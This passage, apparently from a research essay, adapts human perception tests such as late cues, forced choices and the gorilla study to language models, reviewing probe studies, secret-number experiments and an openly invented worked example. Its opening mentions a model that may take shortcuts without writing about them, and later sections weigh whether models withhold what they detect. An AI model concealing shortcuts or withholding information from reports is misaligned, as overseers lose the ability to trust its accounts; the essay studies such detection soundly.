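The model may still represent the shortcuts as shortcuts and have only stopped writing about them, or it may now take them without representing them that way. To help distinguish these cases, researchers could train a probe on the model's hidden states for shortcuts it discussed openly, then test whether the probe also detects shortcuts it didn't mention, which researchers can identify from the solutions.

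## Where the comparison with human perception fails, and how tests must change

Late cues, forced choices and sham trials come from experiments on people and rely on facts about people that may not hold for a language model. Some differences between models and people make models easier to test, while others change what a familiar result means.

### A record that doesn't fade

Sperling's observers forgot much of what was on a large card within a second, so a late tone could fail because little was left to report. A model's key-value cache doesn't fade. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* lists this among the main differences from human cognition, because attention can retrieve results from any earlier position, whereas human working memory is small and degrades within seconds. So if a model can't answer a late question about a picture, either it never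 encoded the answer or the readout failed. Trying other answer formats can help to tell which.

Distance can still matter, because a long text gives attention many more positions to choose from. A product may also cut or summarise the older parts of a conversation, and then the record really is gone. (The contrast with people isn't absolute either. On one theory that Gurnee and colleagues mention, people can also hold items silently, in temporary changes to the connections between neurons, until a cue reactivates them.)

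Phillips suggested that a tone played after the display had disappeared might shape what Sperling's observers experienced. A later instruction cannot change a model's record of a picture in this way, provided the picture comes before every instruction that differs between conditions. If two conditions then ask different questions, the model has the same record of the picture in both, so any difference between its answers must arise after that record is formed.

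### Surprise and repetition

The gorilla can surprise a person only once, but a tester can show the same picture to a model that has no memory of earlier trials, as often as necessary, and ask a different question each time. Each picture can then serve as its own control, as in Shin's comparison of open and narrow instructions.

Repeated runs on the same picture add little, though. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that the tokens so far determine a model's state, and that any randomness enters when the model picks the next token. A person who sees the same faint line twice gets somewhat different evidence each time, and signal detection theory allows for that noise. A model's evidence varies only between pictures, so its d′ describes how well it separates a particular set of pictures. Tests therefore need many different pictures, and repeated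 runs on one picture can't replace them.

A model may also have learned about the famous experiments from its training data. When shown a basketball game and asked to mention anything unusual, it may answer "gorilla" without having detected one, or recognise the test and search more thoroughly than usual. Shin built the written scenarios from templates partly for this reason. Using new objects in new scenes reduces the problem, and matched scenes without the object show how often the model reports it anyway.

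### Reporting habits and guessable options

People differ in how readily they say yes, but a developer can change how readily a model says yes from one version to the next. Shin found that a model's family predicted its omissions better than its size did, and suggests that developers differ in how much weight they give to following instructions and to reporting dangers, though only the developers could check this.

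The same model can also respond differently to different kinds of content. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin its answer with the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the Jacobian lens, and much more so than in the base model, though this is weak evidence that the model was objecting. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the rejected option. When they made it begin with a factual error or a choice that clearly didn't fit the person described, it argued for that opening only 3% of the time. A criterion measured with one kind of content may therefore not apply to another, and testers should measure it again for each new version of a model.

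Forced choice avoids most of these habits, but it lets the model guess. Frontera Del Valle cites two studies that found that many benchmark questions can be answered without the image, from the wording or general knowledge. Options that are easy to guess can therefore inflate a score, while an answer format that is hard to use can lower the same score.

Probes have the same weakness. *CueClash* (2026) tested judgements about three-dimensional relations on 480 items where a visual cue pointed to the wrong answer. The model's answers scored about 51%, while a classifier that used only the input scored about 65%. A probe on the hidden states at the answer position did no better than the classifier, so the probe's success is not evidence that the model had computed the relation.

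A forced choice can also create an answer where there was none. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, studied pictures with two readings, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. For ten of them, LLaVA almost never mentioned either reading in an open description, but when asked which of the two the picture showed, it picked one for all ten. Agate concludes that the model had information about the readings even when it didn't mention them. But a model will probably pick one of two options for almost any picture. Asking the same question about pictures with neither reading would have tested this.

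Agate's evidence from the vision encoder is somewhat better. Features for both readings were active in 50 of 69 pictures. The threshold for "active" was the median level in pictures that clearly showed the other reading, so roughly half of ordinary duck pictures would also count as containing a rabbit. All 12 duck-rabbit drawings met this threshold, well above that rate. Strengthening the rabbit features changed a third of the captions to "rabbit", but the same method never made the model call the woman in another famous drawing young or old.

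### Reading and setting internal states

Ferrara notes that nobody can set a particular representation in a person's brain and then ask about it, so psychologists have to influence representations indirectly by changing the stimulus. With an open model, researchers can set the representation directly, which is probably the biggest advantage of testing models.

However, the inserted state may not behave like a natural one. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), researchers injected concepts into a vision-language model that could report them as seen or as thought. When the concept was also in the picture, the model reported seeing it 87 to 99% of the time and rarely reported a thought as well. When the researchers instead injected concepts taken from text at the image positions, strong injections in early layers led the model to report a thought about half the time, but random vectors did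 so just as often. The damage-matched random control is therefore as necessary with pictures as with text.

### Choices that a model never wrote down

People can easily think of a number and keep it to themselves. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether 17 models could do the same. They use "latent state persistence" for the ability to form an unspoken choice and keep it across several exchanges. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After the same acknowledgement in every trial, they asked whether the number was 1, or 2, and so on, with 200 separate trials for each. A model that had settled on one number and answered honestly would satisfy

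P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

because only one of the ten questions has the answer yes. For 11 of the 17 models, the total was within 0.05 of zero, which means they said no to almost everything. One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, with 1.085. But its total was 2.18 when there were three numbers to choose from and 0.08 when there were twenty, so the good result looks like a coincidence.

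A total near zero doesn't prove that the model had no number, since a model that had one but also had a strong habit of answering "no" would give the same result. The architecture provides a better argument. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains that the cache depends only on the tokens and the fixed weights. Every trial had the same text up to the question, so the model was in the same state each time, and no single trial could have its own secret number.

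A model can still have a default. At a temperature of 0.1, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, and its total was 0.985, about what we would expect if it always "chose" 7. But it might equally have been judging which number people tend to pick.

Shkolnikov told two open models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. Their answers changed across repeated questions only when the choice was left to them. In that case they had never made a particular choice, so the changing answers only resembled forgetting.

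Huang and colleagues' other well-known result is weaker evidence. They had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, which they attribute mainly to its lack of a stable choice of object. But when they told it the object at every step, it still contradicted itself in 158 games, so most of the contradictions probably come from GPT-4o comparing objects poorly.

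Models stick to a secret choice much more reliably when they can write it down in private. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had four models host the word-guessing game. After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation, asked one copy for the secret word, and asked each of the others about one candidate that fitted the clues so far. The models confirmed the word they had named and rejected the other candidates in only 2 to 12% of games. This rose to 82 to 98% when their private reasoning stayed in the prompt. Keeping the reasoning worked less reliably when the models played a patient with a hidden disease (16 to 82%).

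Even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that there was a secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a game in which the player guesses a five-digit number and learns how many digits are right. A host that hasn't chosen a number can avoid contradicting itself by always giving an answer that leaves at least one number possible. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average against this host, the same as against an honest one.

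Hidden states can still contain more than what is already in the text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) cites evidence that models plan a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it. But the text so far determines such a plan, whereas a free choice of number would have to differ between runs with identical text.

The main consequence for perception is that asking a model about the past can't establish what it represented then. After the gorilla video, experimenters ask people whether they noticed anything while they were counting. A model's answer to that question comes from a new state, which the question itself helped to produce. Testers therefore have to look at the hidden states from when the model was counting. If the model reasons before answering, they should also record whether its earlier reasoning was still in the prompt, because some products discard it after each turn and others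 keep it.

### What "perceived" could mean for a model

Shin defends comparing models with people by arguing that the comparison is between behaviours, whatever their causes. The comparison has been useful as a source of tests that few people would otherwise have thought to run on a model.

Similar behaviour doesn't show a similar mechanism, as Shin accepts. The usual explanation of inattentional blindness is that human attention has a limited capacity, and transformers don't have the same bottleneck. Shin also calls the match between people and models quantitative, but the models left out the star in 46 to 100% of the counting trials, a range wide enough to match almost any human result. All such figures also depend on the pictures and instructions that the experimenters chose.

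Gurnee and colleagues also point out that people can be conscious of images and planned movements as well as words. The model representations that they found to drive reports are organised around words, so a model might fail to report an odd shape only because the shape has no name. A tester can avoid this by using objects with ordinary names or letting the model choose a matching picture.

Another problem is that researchers define "perceived" in incompatible ways. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) defines perception as the ability to take in and process sensory information, and includes text. By that definition, a model that calls a blue banana yellow may well have perceived the blue. *From Perception to Cognition* (2025) also requires the model to extract the visual information that the task needs and align it with the question, which this model arguably failed to do. *Can Machines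 Really See Objects in Images?* (2026) argues that a model that sorts pictures into categories supplied by people doesn't truly see the objects.

It's clearer to say that the blue was decodable at certain positions, and then test whether the model used that information. Both claims are narrow, because information may be decodable with one probe but not another, and a model may use it in one task but not another. But an experiment can show either claim to be wrong, whereas nobody can test whether the model "perceived" blue without first defining the word.

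No result here settles whether models have experiences. In people, reports are the main evidence about experience, but researchers still disagree about what Sperling's observers experienced. Training shapes what models say about themselves, and the accuracy of these self-reports is itself in dispute. Gurnee and colleagues also say that their findings do not bear on theories that tie consciousness to biology or to the physical structure of the brain.

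Theories based on function don't agree on how to interpret the results either. Breaking a line at the right place without being able to report its length resembles blindsight. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether a reportable label is such a representation or just the same information in a more accessible form. Recurrent processing theory, among others, requires feedback loops, which a single pass through a transformer lacks. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a deep stack of layers might serve the same function, but a supporter of the theory could reasonably disagree.

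### A combined test with invented numbers

Suppose researchers take 200 street photographs and make two edited copies of each. In one copy, they add an unexpected object to the road, using a teapot for half of the photographs and an accordion for the other half. In the other copy, they add a litter bin in the same place, because a probe might learn to detect the editing if they left that copy unedited. This gives 200 pictures with an unexpected object and 200 without.

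The model first sees each picture, then has to count the parked cars and mention anything out of place. The researchers return to the cache for the picture alone before the cue and again before the forced choice, so that no answer affects another. All the numbers below are invented.

| Step | 200 with the object | 200 without | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free report | mentions something out of place in 60 | does so in 4 | d′ = 1.53, c = 1.29 |
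| Cue: is anything at this spot out of place? | says yes to 150 | says yes to 20 | d′ = 1.96, c = 0.30 |
| Forced choice: teapot or accordion? | correct for 180 | picks the object from the other copy for 102 | 90%, against 51% from the scene alone |

The model leaves out 140 of the 200 objects in its free reports. The cue raises the share reported from 30% to 75%, mostly by lowering the model's criterion (c). If d′ stayed at 1.53, lowering c to 0.30 would by itself raise the share to 68%. A small gain in sensitivity is expected because the cue keeps odd-looking things elsewhere in the picture from misleading the model.

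In the forced choice, the model can also identify the objects, including 122 of the 140 it had left out. It does no better than chance with the litter-bin copies, so it can't infer the right object from the street alone.

Next, the researchers train a probe on other photographs to detect an unexpected object. It has an AUC of 0.97 at the image positions and 0.95 at the last position before the free report. A classifier that uses only the pixels gets 0.60, and a probe trained on shuffled labels gets 0.50.

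The intervention removes the probe's direction from the hidden state at the last position for the 140 pictures with missing reports. This lowers the log-probability of a fixed sentence that mentions the object by 2.1, which makes the sentence about eight times less likely. Removing an equally disruptive random direction lowers it by only 0.1. The information therefore made the model more likely to mention the object, even though its report left the object out.

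The table shows what each of the five reasons for a missing report would typically produce when the picture contains the object. The last two columns refer to the moment before the free report.

| Reason | Cue | Forced choice | Probe at the image positions | Probe at the last position | Effect of removing the information there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never encoded | no help | chance | chance | chance | none |
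| Lost before the last position | may help | may be above chance | above chance | chance | none |
| Criterion too high | helps | above chance | above chance | above chance | correct report less likely |
| Distorted by the readout | may not help | worse than the probe, perhaps below chance | above chance | above chance | none, or correct report more likely |
| Withheld | helps unless the model also denies it when asked | above chance unless the model hides it there too | above chance | often above chance | varies |

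The invented results rule out the first reason and make the second and fourth unlikely. They fit withholding just as well as a criterion that is too high. Post-training might have taught the model to keep to the main task and mention other things only when asked. Such a model would also leave the object out of its free report and answer the cue and the forced choice correctly, and the object would still be decodable at the last position. Removing the information could make a report less likely here too, if the training had made such reports rarer without eliminating them.

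The researchers could try larger and clearer objects. Because these provide stronger evidence, reports should become more frequent if the cause is a high criterion, but change little if the model has learned never to mention side matters. However, a model that has learned to mention side matters only when they are obvious would also report such objects more often, so an increase in reports would not distinguish this habit from a high criterion.

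If the probe's AUC at the last position were instead 0.52 and removing its direction there had no effect, information about the object would probably have been lost before reaching that position, while the model was counting cars. The model could still be withholding the object, because a model can decline to mention something without first retrieving it, as the secret-keeping models did when they refused to answer.
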